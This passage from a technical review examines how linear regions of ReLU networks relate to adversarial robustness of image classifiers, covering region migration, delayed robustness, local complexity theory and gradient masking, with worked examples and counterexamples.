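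Later work suggests that training does not need to reward stable gradients explicitly. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplified GradAlign until only random noise on the training images remained, and the noise alone still prevented the failure that GradAlign was designed to prevent.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses linearity to set the size of the attack step. It compares the gradients before and after the step, both of which training already computes, and takes larger steps while they agree and smaller ones when they diverge. In one training run, the agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before a gap became visible between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD.

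Teymourian and colleagues attribute the failure partly to using perturbations of one fixed size. A network that had failed after training at 8/255 still did well under FGSM at 6/255 but much worse at 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued against a related explanation. When they trained with PGD restricted to perturbations that changed every pixel value by the full 8/255, accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction. Varied perturbations are therefore unnecessary when the training attack is strong, though they may still help when it takes only one step.

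### Robust training also removes boundaries

Conversely, training a network for robustness reduces its number of linear regions, even when the loss does not explicitly target them. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the regions along lines from test images and found up to five times fewer in networks trained with PGD or DiffAI than in ordinary ones. The reduction was greatest with DiffAI, which trains on provable bounds.

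*CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of certified training methods, reports the same pattern for unstable neurons. Both adversarial and certified training greatly reduced their share, and certified training reduced it more. With training and testing at ε = 0.1, the certified method IBP left a third as many unstable neurons as the adversarial method EDAC.

The cause is fairly clear for certified training, because removing unstable neurons tightens the bounds that the training loss depends on and so lowers the loss. Adversarial training doesn't directly reward removing them. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network robust, whether robustness leads to fewer regions, or whether something else causes both.

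Smaller weights could both reduce the number of regions and make a network more robust. An l∞ perturbation of size ε can change a first-layer neuron's z by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If this bound is less than |z|, the neuron can't switch. Small weights also limit how much the perturbation affects the output. Xiao and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear network amounts to penalising this sum of absolute weights, and they found that it also produced sparser weights in deeper networks. If this explanation is right, region counts could fall as robustness rises without the fall making the network more robust.

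*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reports that some researchers have also seen region counts fall late in ordinary training as robustness improved. This drop is harder to explain as a side effect of robust training.

### How the results compare with recent ones

More recent networks have much higher proven accuracy than these early ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MMR with adversarial training had a proven accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 66.0% for one of the networks with certified training from the 2026 verification competition. At 8/255, Xiao and colleagues proved robustness for 20.27% of images, compared with 35.5% for the best of those networks. Better training accounts for only part of the gain, because the newer results also used a faster verifier and longer time limits.

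Accuracy under attack has risen too. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scores 73.71% at 8/255, about 21 points above Qin and colleagues' best result, although the networks and attacks differ. Making regions larger or neurons more stable helps most with proving robustness, and the highest scores under attack still come from networks without such proofs.

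## How do the regions change during training, and does robustness follow?

Training also rearranges the linear regions when there is no penalty on region boundaries. The new arrangement depends partly on choices that barely affect accuracy, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Some researchers have reported that if training continues long after a network fits its training data, region boundaries move away from the data and accuracy under attack rises. If this happened generally, networks could become robust without adversarial training.

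### Similar accuracy, different regions

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST. They used two learning rates and tested batch normalisation and dropout. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's z using its mean and spread over the current batch of training inputs. Dropout turns off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

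To measure how wide a region is, Zhang and Wu computed the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. Suppose the region consists of the points x where wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron i. A ball with centre c and radius r fits if

wᵢ·c + bᵢ ≥ r‖wᵢ‖ for every i,

so a linear program can find the largest r. The ball must also stay within the allowed pixel values.

Unlike the region radius d_B, this measure does not depend on where the input lies in its region. In the four-region network with inputs between 0 and 1, the region where both neurons are active is a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The largest ball that fits inside it has a radius of 0.207. The input (0.91, 0.89) is in this triangle but only 0.014 from its edge.

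Batch normalisation produced the narrowest regions. The table shows two other properties of the regions that contain test images: the average number of classes in the region, and the average distance from the image to the farthest point that Zhang and Wu computed in the region.

| Training | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Classes in the region | Distance to farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
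| Ordinary | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.12 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.77 | 23.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.08 | 14.9 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.62 | 7.6 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.01 | 25.3 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.05 | 25.4 |

With ordinary training, the lower learning rate raised the average number of classes in a region from about one to almost nine out of ten, while accuracy hardly changed. This contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that a network will rarely assign different classes to two inputs in the same region. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so no two images could be more than 56 apart. Many regions therefore stretched across a large part of the input space, even if they were narrow in other directions. The other classes in a region may begin far from the image, so a region with several classes does not necessarily indicate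 vulnerability.

Zhang and Wu also followed a straight path from each test image to the average image of another class. The region where the predicted class changed was usually narrower than the test image's own region. On a path to an adversarial example found by PGD, the region where the class changed was closer in width to the image's own. So in these networks, attacks did not typically cross the decision boundary where the regions were narrowest.

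### Training without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images, usually by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Unlike self-distillation methods such as SimSiam and BYOL, contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares these methods with supervised training over 100 passes through the data. It uses SplineCam to count the regions in a plane through three images from different classes. Each cell gives the number of regions, followed by the accuracy.

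| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 12,817; 88.0% | 78,178; 80.1% |
| SimCLR | 4,297; 83.5% | 8,080; 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731; 66.4% | 35,996; 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653; 79.2% | 10,731; 75.2% |
| BYOL | 3,730; 67.7% | 20,946; 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl attribute the low region counts to training on pairs of altered copies, which encourages inputs to share activation patterns. They consider fewer regions desirable, partly because earlier work linked them to robustness, but they measured accuracy, not robustness. Accuracy does not follow the region count closely. MoCo had at least twice as many regions as SimCLR on both datasets and was less accurate.

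A very low region count can also mean that training has failed. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that SimSiam needs, the network collapsed towards giving the same output for every image. By about step 150, only around 5% of the initial regions remained. A common warning sign, a shrinking spread of outputs, did not appear until around step 400. Small perturbations hardly affect a collapsed network, but only because its output barely depends on the input.

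*Expressivity Saturation* describes a similar failure in small supervised networks. When the networks had to fit more points with random labels, they formed far fewer regions and, in the hardest cases, no useful decision boundary. Hanin and Rolnick found the opposite, that more memorisation produced more regions, so the effect of a harder task depends on the network and how it is trained.

### How many regions are near an input?

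The number of regions across a whole plane can rise while the regions around the data become larger. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) therefore calculates an upper limit on the number of regions within a radius r of an input. It bounds how much each neuron's pre-activation z can change within that ball, which identifies neurons that cannot switch on or off there. If C other neurons might switch, at most 2^C regions intersect the ball.

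To compute the bound, the method combines all the neurons in the previous layer that are known to be affine throughout the ball into a single affine function, which can change by at most r times the length of its coefficient vector. It then adds the largest possible effect of each remaining neuron. This gives a tighter bound than treating every neuron separately, because opposing effects can cancel within the combined function.

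Zhu and colleagues applied the method, with r = 0.4, to small networks that distinguish handwritten 0s from 4s in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. Over 20 passes through the data, the average limit fell for the first several passes and then rose, while the distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. The boundaries therefore moved away from the training data only in the early passes, although Zhu and colleagues summarise the result as boundaries moving away from the data.

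### Estimating local complexity with a frame of points

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, studied larger networks and trained them for much longer. They estimate the local complexity around an input x as follows:

1. Choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Place two points along each direction, at x + rvₚ and x − rvₚ. Together, the 2P points form a cross-shaped frame around x.
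2. Compute the z of every first-layer neuron at all the points. Count the neurons whose z is positive at some points and negative at others.
3. Apply the ReLU, pass the points to the next layer and count again. Continue to the last hidden layer.
4. Add the counts for all the layers.

Most experiments used 25 directions, which give 50 points, with r = 0.005. The estimate counts neurons whose boundaries cut the frame rather than counting regions. It also differs from the local complexity in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, which is a density averaged over the data.

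In the first layer, z is affine, so a boundary cuts the solid shape whose corners are the frame points exactly when the signs of z at those corners differ. In later layers, the shape may have bent, so its corners no longer describe it fully. For example, a second-layer neuron could have z = t(x) − 0.9, where t rises linearly from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.5 and falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. With x = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the frame points are 0.1 and 0.9, and z is −0.7 at both. The estimate therefore misses this neuron, even though z changes sign at 0.45 and 0.55.

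A smaller frame reduces this problem. Humayun and colleagues measured how much the frame changed shape as it passed through a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The distortion was low and stable for r up to about 0.014, but for larger frames it grew almost exponentially with depth. They also compared the estimate at a radius of 0.001 with exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 points during the training of an MNIST network, and found the same rises and falls.

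At these settings, the frame covers a very small neighbourhood. In 3,072 dimensions, the best aligned of 25 random directions usually has only about 4% of its length perpendicular to a given boundary. With r = 0.005, the frame therefore usually detects only CIFAR-10 boundaries within about 0.0002 of the image. An attack with an l∞ radius of 0.03 can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.66. The estimate can show whether boundaries have become sparser right next to an image, but most of the path to an adversarial example lies far outside the frame. Humayun and colleagues report similar trends with larger frames, though these are less reliable in deep networks.

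### A fall, a rise and a second fall

In most of the networks that Humayun and colleagues studied, local complexity around the data fell soon after training began, rose until the network fitted the training data, and then fell again. The first fall did not occur in every network. It was absent, for example, from a fully connected network that began with unusually large weights.

The first two phases resemble what Zhu and colleagues saw over 20 passes through the data. The final fall can take much longer to appear. When Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200, the final fall began after roughly 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes.

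During this phase, local complexity also fell around random points in the input space. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to locate the boundaries on planes through three training images. Many boundaries had moved close to the decision boundary, leaving larger regions around the images. The researchers call this movement region migration. In a network trained from large initial weights, two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions at step 95,381, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

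The steepest slopes in these slices were also near the decision boundary. A classifier plausibly needs more pieces there because its scores have to change. Humayun and colleagues could not explain why region boundaries first gather around the training data and later move away.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac–Rice Formulas*, found a similar redistribution on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, using line segments between data points instead of frames. They first derived how many times neurons should switch along a line before training. With a one-dimensional input t and a standard choice of random weights, a neuron in layer ℓ of a very wide network switches at an average rate of

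√(2ℓ) × σ / (π(2t² + ℓσ²))

per unit of length, where σ is the typical size of a bias. Over the whole line, this adds up to one switch per neuron in every layer, with the switches concentrated near t = 0.

The corresponding calculation for the real data accurately predicted the counts before training. After training, neurons switched less often between two inputs of the same class and more often between inputs of different classes. This agrees with the difference that Black and colleagues found in InceptionV1. Özkan and Hirsch did not test robustness.

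### The late rise in accuracy under attack

Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues report a similar delay in robustness, which they call delayed robustness. They trained networks on unperturbed images and attacked the test images with PGD throughout training, at l∞ radii from 0.03 to 0.20. The attack took 100 steps for MNIST and 10 for the other image datasets, each of size 0.0156.

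In the MNIST network, accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps, long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to improve under attack at about the same point, and by step 200,000 its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its ordinary accuracy. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, showed the same late rise.

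In each case, the final fall in local complexity began before accuracy under attack rose, so region migration could have caused the rise. But a third change, such as a widening gap between class scores, could also have caused both. Humayun and colleagues did not move the boundaries independently to see whether robustness would follow.

They did change the training conditions, as the table shows. "Earlier" and "later" refer to when robustness rose or when the associated region migration occurred.

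| Change | Network and dataset | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
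| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Adding batch normalisation | Convolutional network and ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, had a less consistent effect than the table suggests. In other comparisons, it made region migration happen earlier or later, depending on the amount. Nearly all these experiments used the Adam optimiser, so it is unclear how much the timing depends on the choice of optimiser.

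### Why batch normalisation gets in the way

The effect of batch normalisation is the most important exception, because most high-performing image classifiers at the time used it. Suppose a neuron receives inputs h from the previous layer. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average μ of w·h, so before any learned shift, the neuron switches on the hyperplane w·h = μ. For a fixed w, the average squared distance from the batch to a hyperplane w·h = m is

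average of (w·h − m)² / ‖w‖².

Setting m = μ minimises the mean squared distance from the batch to the hyperplane, because the average of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest mean squared distance to them. For instance, if ‖w‖ = 1 and w·h is 1, 2 and 6 for three inputs, the neuron switches at 3, between the second and third inputs. With a threshold of 0, all three would be on the same side.

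Batch normalisation also adds a learned shift, which can move the hyperplane away again, so this argument does not rule out migration. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, local complexity was higher with batch normalisation and fell by less late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on full ImageNet, local complexity rose throughout training. So although the paper's title says "always", long training does not push boundaries away from the data in every case.

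### Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

PGD is a weak test in some of these experiments. Ten steps of 0.0156 can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so at radii of 0.16 and 0.20 the attack cannot reach the full radius unless it starts away from the original image.

Long training can also cause gradient masking. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, further training can still lower the usual classification loss by widening the gaps between the network's scores. If the gaps exceed about 100, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 could have this effect without moving the decision boundary. It is unclear whether this affected the results of Humayun and colleagues, but a rise in robustness measured only with PGD cannot rule it out. AutoAttack is a better test because it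 does not rely only on gradients.

Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack also rose in one additional experiment. A separate group, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, found the same rise on an MNIST network, where local complexity also fell (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). They attribute the regions' migration to a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. However, their attack radius was only 0.03, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in the earlier MNIST tests.

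The result does not always hold under AutoAttack. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 passes over the data, with weight decay but no adversarial training. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack at an l∞ radius of 4/255 declined as training continued. The network had no biases and was not trained with the usual classification loss, and either difference could have affected the outcome. The experiment still shows that very long training alone is not enough to make a network robust.

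None of these experiments shows that delayed robustness is as large as the gain from adversarial training. Humayun and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison. Their smallest radius, 0.03, is close to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where even the top RobustBench entry is much less accurate under attack than on ordinary images. Long training would be a simple defence if it let an ordinary ResNet18 keep almost all its accuracy at that radius, but earlier results make this unlikely. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Croce and colleagues failed on most images at a quarter of that radius. That network may have trained for less time, so testing the claim requires comparing both networks directly under AutoAttack at the same radius.

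### Reducing the slopes directly

Walker and colleagues' method, GrokAlign, adds a penalty on the network's Jacobian to the loss. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and within a linear region it equals V. The penalty is the Frobenius norm of V (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over the training inputs, so it favours gentle slopes.

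They argue that the penalty also aligns V with the input, meaning that each row of V becomes a multiple of x. Their theorem is about a network with limited slopes and no constant term in the regions that contain training data. If it minimises the loss, its V is aligned at every training input. A second theorem links alignment to robustness when all the rows of V are multiples of one vector v. The decision distance of the region's affine function is then

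d_D = v·x / ‖v‖ = ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and x and the prediction is correct. This distance is greatest when v points in the same direction as x. The length of v cancels out, so under these assumptions gentler slopes help only by changing the angle.

With perfect alignment, d_D equals ‖x‖, the length of the image. The true distance to the decision boundary is smaller whenever a correctly classified image of another class lies less than ‖x‖ from x. Certifying a radius would also require a lower bound on the region radius d_B, which alignment does not provide.

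The experimental evidence is stronger. On the 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the network with the GrokAlign penalty became more robust under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the one with only weight decay became less robust. On an MNIST task designed to produce grokking, the baseline took 7.56 times as many steps as GrokAlign to reach 85% test accuracy with the usual classification loss, and 1.69 times as many with a squared-error loss. When Walker and colleagues instead kept the norm of V high, the network did not generalise.

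These interventions are better evidence of cause than a correlation between some measure and robustness. But they act on the slopes, not on the positions of the boundaries. In slices through an MNIST network trained with GrokAlign, the regions around the data also became larger, much as they do during region migration. The gain in robustness could therefore come from gentler slopes, better alignment, larger regions or a combination of these. The high-norm MNIST experiment measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so it does not show which of them robustness requires.

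Networks can probably become robust without alignment. In the same MNIST setting, Walker and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training and measured the cosines between the rows of V and the training inputs. The largest was 0.274, compared with 0.283 for the baseline and 0.478 for GrokAlign. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness by some means other than alignment.

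To isolate the effect of the boundaries, an experiment would have to move them while keeping the slopes and the gaps between scores roughly the same. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) uses a penalty that could help, because it pulls boundaries towards the data to create finer regions there. If networks trained with this penalty stayed equally robust despite the extra boundaries, region migration would look more like a side effect than a cause of robustness.

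## Does a low density of regions near the data imply robustness?

The training experiments don't show whether sparse region boundaries make a network robust or merely accompany robustness, but a theorem could. Daroczy (2020) suggested in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* that training rearranges the regions in a way that may affect robustness, but the paper's experiments concern the gap between training and test accuracy. The most developed theory is in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, where Patel and Montúfar try to explain the region migration that Humayun and colleagues observed. They argue that a low density of boundaries limits the network's average slope over the data, and that a small average slope makes adversarial examples harder to find or, in some settings, rules them out.

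### Boundaries per unit of volume

With fixed weights, a small enough ball around almost any input contains no boundary, so the density of boundary there would be zero. Patel and Montúfar avoid this by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the bias of every hidden neuron, which shifts the boundaries at random. They take the expected amount of boundary inside a ball around x (in two dimensions, the total length of the lines) and divide it by the ball's volume. As the ball shrinks, this ratio approaches a density D(x), and the local complexity is the average of D(x) over the data. The frame method of Humayun and colleagues instead counts the neurons that switch within a small fixed neighbourhood.

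For a neuron with one input, z = wx + b, the switching point lies within r of x if the noise falls in an interval of width 2r|w|. The probability is about 2r|w| × φ(z), where

φ(z) = e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

is the density of the noise. Dividing by the interval's length, 2r, gives |w| × φ(z). In a network with many inputs and neurons, the corresponding formula is

D(x) = sum over hidden neurons i of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ × φ(zᵢ(x)),

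where the average is over the noise in earlier layers. The sum leaves out neurons that cannot affect the output because some later layer is entirely inactive, which rarely happens in wide networks. A neuron therefore adds to the density if it is close to switching and its z changes quickly with the input.

The four-region network has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5. Both neurons have a gradient of length √2. The table lists D for σ = 0.1 and the true l2 distance to the decision boundary.

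| Input | Density D | Distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.6) | 0.00000009 | 0.032 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.76 | 0.285 |
| (0.1, 1) | 3.4 | 0.816 |
| (0.4, 0.45) | 6.8 | 0.212 |

The input with almost no boundary near it is by far the most vulnerable of the four. These inputs show that D is a poor guide to the robustness of a single prediction, but they do not refute the theory, which concerns averages over a dataset.

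### From density to slope

The first step of the argument uses the chain rule to bound the slope of the output. The output depends on the input only through the neurons of any given layer, so its slope is at most C times the sum of those neurons' slopes, where C is the steepest slope of the rest of the network (its Lipschitz constant). At (1, 0.8), the two neurons' slopes add up to about 2.83 and C is √5, or about 2.24, so the slope of f is at most about 6.3. The actual slope is √10, or about 3.2.

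The density contains the same neuron slopes, each weighted by φ(z). The weight is tiny for a neuron that is far from switching, so the density can miss a steep neuron. Patel and Montúfar therefore choose a cutoff η. Neurons with |z| below η have a weight of at least

c = e^(−η²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

and the theorem makes an allowance for the others. For a network with L layers, the result is

average slope ≤ C / (L × c) × (local complexity + allowances),

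where C is now the largest of the Lipschitz constants, one for each layer. A second allowance covers the neurons that cannot affect the output.

The allowances can contribute much more to the theorem's bound than the density does. If all the data lay at (1.2, 0.6), the local complexity would be practically zero, yet the slope there is 3.2. Even with the best choice of η, the theorem only bounds the slope by about 10, and nearly all of that comes from the allowance for neurons far from switching. The chain rule gives a tighter bound of 6.3 without using the density.

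### Lower density with steeper slopes

C can grow while the density falls. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and multiplying the output weights by 1,000 leaves f unchanged at every input, so the regions and decisions stay the same. But the neurons' gradients become a thousand times smaller, while the noise in the biases is as large as before. The density becomes about 0.011 at all four inputs in the table. At (0.4, 0.45) it falls by a factor of about 600, and at (1.2, 0.6) it rises by a factor of more than 100,000. C grows from 2.24 to 2,236, so the theorem still holds, but we can infer very little about the slope from it.

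Training can shift weight magnitude between layers in a similar way, so a drop in this measure does not necessarily mean that boundaries have moved away from the data. The measure would be unaffected by such changes only if the noise level scaled with each neuron's weights.

Experiments by Patel and Montúfar show that C matters in practice. They trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. When the initial weights were twice as large as usual, the density and the average slope both fell late in training, and accuracy under attack rose. With the usual initial weights, the density again fell and accuracy under attack again rose, but the average slope increased. Eight repetitions gave a similar result.

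Patel and Montúfar attribute the increase to growing Lipschitz constants. Computing these constants exactly is hard, so they used an upper estimate that treats every neuron as active. The average slope divided by this estimate did fall along with the density, as the theorem requires. They acknowledge that their theory does not fully describe these dynamics.

The second run also counts against the idea that a lower average slope caused the robustness, since robustness improved while the slope rose. This could happen if the gap between scores grew faster than the slope, but the theorem does not involve this gap.

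### Why a small average slope is not enough

Patel and Montúfar prove the second step only for networks with one input. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the output at x is greater than γ. Let p be the data's lowest probability density within ε of x. If the average slope over the data is at most p × γ, there is no adversarial example within ε of x.

The proof is that the output must fall by more than γ between x and the adversarial example to become negative, so the slopes along that stretch of the line add up to more than γ. The data have a density of at least p there, so this stretch alone makes the average slope greater than p × γ. For example, if the data are spread evenly from 0 to 10, p is 0.1, and an average slope of at most 0.2 protects every input whose output is above 2.

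With more than one input, the straight path to an adversarial example has no volume, so it contributes nothing to an average over volume. The network can be steep near that path and flat everywhere else. Suppose the data fill a ball of radius 1 around x. The output is 1 except in a smaller ball of radius 0.1, centred 0.2 from x, where it falls steadily to −1 at the centre with a slope of 20. The nearest adversarial example is 0.15 from x.

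With one input, the dip takes up a tenth of the data's range, so it raises the average slope by 2. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the dip takes up 10^−3,072 of the volume and has no measurable effect on the average. A ReLU network can form a similar dip with flat sides. No realistic sample of images would reveal it, but an attack that searches for low outputs might find it.

A bound on the largest slope near an input x guarantees some robustness in any number of dimensions. If the slope is at most S everywhere within ε of x, no perturbation shorter than both ε and f(x)/S can change the class. This is why certification methods bound the network over a whole neighbourhood instead of averaging over inputs.

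Patel and Montúfar also argue that small gradients limit gradient-based attacks such as PGD. This is evidence of robustness only if other kinds of attack fail too.

### The same regions with different robustness

The four-region network also gives a counterexample. Changing its output constant from 0.5 to −0.39 leaves every region boundary and slope unchanged, so any measure that depends only on the regions and slopes stays the same. At (1, 0.8), however, f falls from 0.9 to 0.01, and the distance to the decision boundary from 0.285 to 0.003.

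Fitting the training data does not rule out such a poor choice of constant. Suppose the training set consists of (1, 0.8), labelled positive, and (1.2, 0.6), labelled negative. Any constant between −0.4 and 0.4 classifies both correctly. A constant of 0 puts each input 0.126 from the decision boundary, while −0.39 puts one of them only 0.003 away. A loss that favours wide margins moves the constant towards the middle of this range, but this effect is unrelated to the number of regions.

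Density can also rise with almost no loss of robustness. Suppose we add 1,000 hidden neurons whose boundaries cross the area around the data in random directions, each with input weights of length 1 and an output weight of one millionth. The new lines can create about half a million regions. If each neuron's z stays below 2 near the data, the output changes by at most 0.002 and the slope by at most 0.001. The distance from (1, 0.8) to the decision boundary changes by less than 0.001. The new boundaries still count in full toward the density, because the formula for D does not contain the output weights.

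Scaling a network's output changes its slope but not its robustness. Multiplying the output weights and constant by 10 raises the slope at (1, 0.8) from 3.2 to 32 and f from 0.9 to 9. The ratio of f to the slope is still 0.285, and neither the regions nor the decisions change. Dividing by 1,000 would make the average slope 1,000 times smaller without making the network more robust.

Counterexamples of this kind show that a proof cannot assume that low density implies robustness, but they don't establish how trained networks usually behave. In trained networks, density, slopes and score gaps may change together. But Croce and colleagues' penalty on region boundaries mostly increased the distance within which robustness could be proven, rather than the distance at which attacks found adversarial examples. This suggests that density, slopes and score gaps can also change separately in practice.

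### Low-rank features and weight decay

Patel and Montúfar also ask why training should reduce the density. Their first answer involves the local rank of a layer. This is the number of independent directions in which its neurons' z can move when the input moves slightly, averaged over the data. If the slopes have an upper limit, a low rank limits the sum of the neurons' slopes, and so the density.

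They tested this by training a four-layer network to predict one set of correlated random numbers from another. Late in training, both the local rank and the density dropped sharply. Over six runs, the correlation between the two was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, the rank changed in a more complicated way.

Low-rank features can still leave a network vulnerable. Suppose a positive and a negative class each consist of 50 clusters, and the 100 cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Suppose also that a network has two hidden neurons, one of which adds up the input's components along the 50 positive centres while the other does the same for the negative centres, and that its output is the first minus the second. This network classifies every centre correctly, with an output of 1 or −1, and has only four regions.

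If we start at a positive centre, subtract 0.01 along every positive direction and add 0.01 along every negative one, the first neuron drops from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output reaches zero. This perturbation has a length of only 0.1, although the centres are 1.41 apart and it would take a perturbation of 0.71 to change the output of a nearest-centre classifier. With K clusters in total, the perturbation has length 1/√K.

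*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) proves that networks of this type are vulnerable to perturbations of radius proportional to 1/√K. It also conjectures that training from small initial weights produces a network close to this type. A network that represented each cluster separately would be more robust but would need more directions, so in this case the higher-rank network is the more robust one.

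The second answer is weight decay, which keeps weights, and therefore neuron slopes, small. Patel and Montúfar bound the density of regions by a power of the overall size of the weights, and they state the bound in terms of the smallest weights that could compute the same function. That version cannot hold for every set of weights, because shrinking only the output weights lowers the bound without changing the density. It is more plausible once weight decay has brought the network's weights close to those smallest weights.

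Across their training runs, a related bound that depends on weight decay accounted for about 70% of the variation in final density. More weight decay also seemed to make the drop happen earlier, whereas Humayun and colleagues found that it could either speed up or delay region migration.

The argument about weight decay relies on theory in which long training leads towards the smallest weights that satisfy

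y × f(x) ≥ 1 for every training input x with label y = ±1.

For deep networks, Patel and Montúfar bound the density of regions at the best solution to the problem of making the weights as small as possible while keeping y × f(x) ≥ 1 on the training inputs. But *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), by Vardi and colleagues, proves that when the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and meet its other assumptions, every network with one hidden layer that satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum of this problem is non-robust, however wide it is. The constraint sets a minimum for y × f(x) as the weights shrink, but it doesn't require the decision boundary to be far from the inputs.

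Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, find a similar conflict for data in clusters whose centres are weakly correlated. Gradient-based training with one hidden layer produces networks that classify new data well but are vulnerable to small l2 perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. A preference for simple solutions can therefore improve accuracy on unperturbed data and still leave the network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

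### Flat regions and gradient masking

A network with few linear regions near the data can look more robust than it is. For example, the gradient is zero in the flat region around (0.4, 0.45), so FGSM has no direction in which to perturb the input. This is a small example of gradient masking.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a way to make almost any network flat nearly everywhere. A staircase function first rounds each input value to one of a fixed set of levels, and the rest of the network then processes the result. The gradient is zero on every step, but the classifier remains about as vulnerable as before. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which can be as narrow as desired, makes the function continuous.

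ReLU neurons can build this staircase. Two of them make a step that rises from 0 to 1 over a ramp of width δ:

(ReLU(t − a) − ReLU(t − a − δ)) / δ.

We can place 255 such steps, one midway between each pair of adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image, and divide their sum by 255. This leaves every ordinary image unchanged, so the new network gives it exactly the same scores as the original. Any adversarial example made of whole brightness levels still works. But each image now lies in a flat region that extends almost half a brightness level, or about 0.002, in every pixel value.

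The frame method would give a local complexity of zero around practically every CIFAR-10 image, because with r = 0.005 its test points typically change each pixel value by only about 0.0001 and so all stay on the same steps. FGSM would fail, and PGD would almost always fail too. An attack that compares scores without using gradients could still find the original adversarial examples. Patel and Montúfar's density would probably be high, because adding noise of 0.05 to the biases, as they do in one illustration, would shift the steps by several brightness levels.

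Goodfellow was criticizing CLEVER, a score that estimates the distance to an adversarial example from gradients at many random points nearby. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that many sampled points are likely to include some outside any small area with masked gradients, and that using the network's outputs before the final softmax avoids some causes of zero gradients. It accepts that staircases need separate treatment. Random sampling would reveal the slopes around (0.4, 0.45), but not a thin corridor in a space with thousands of dimensions.

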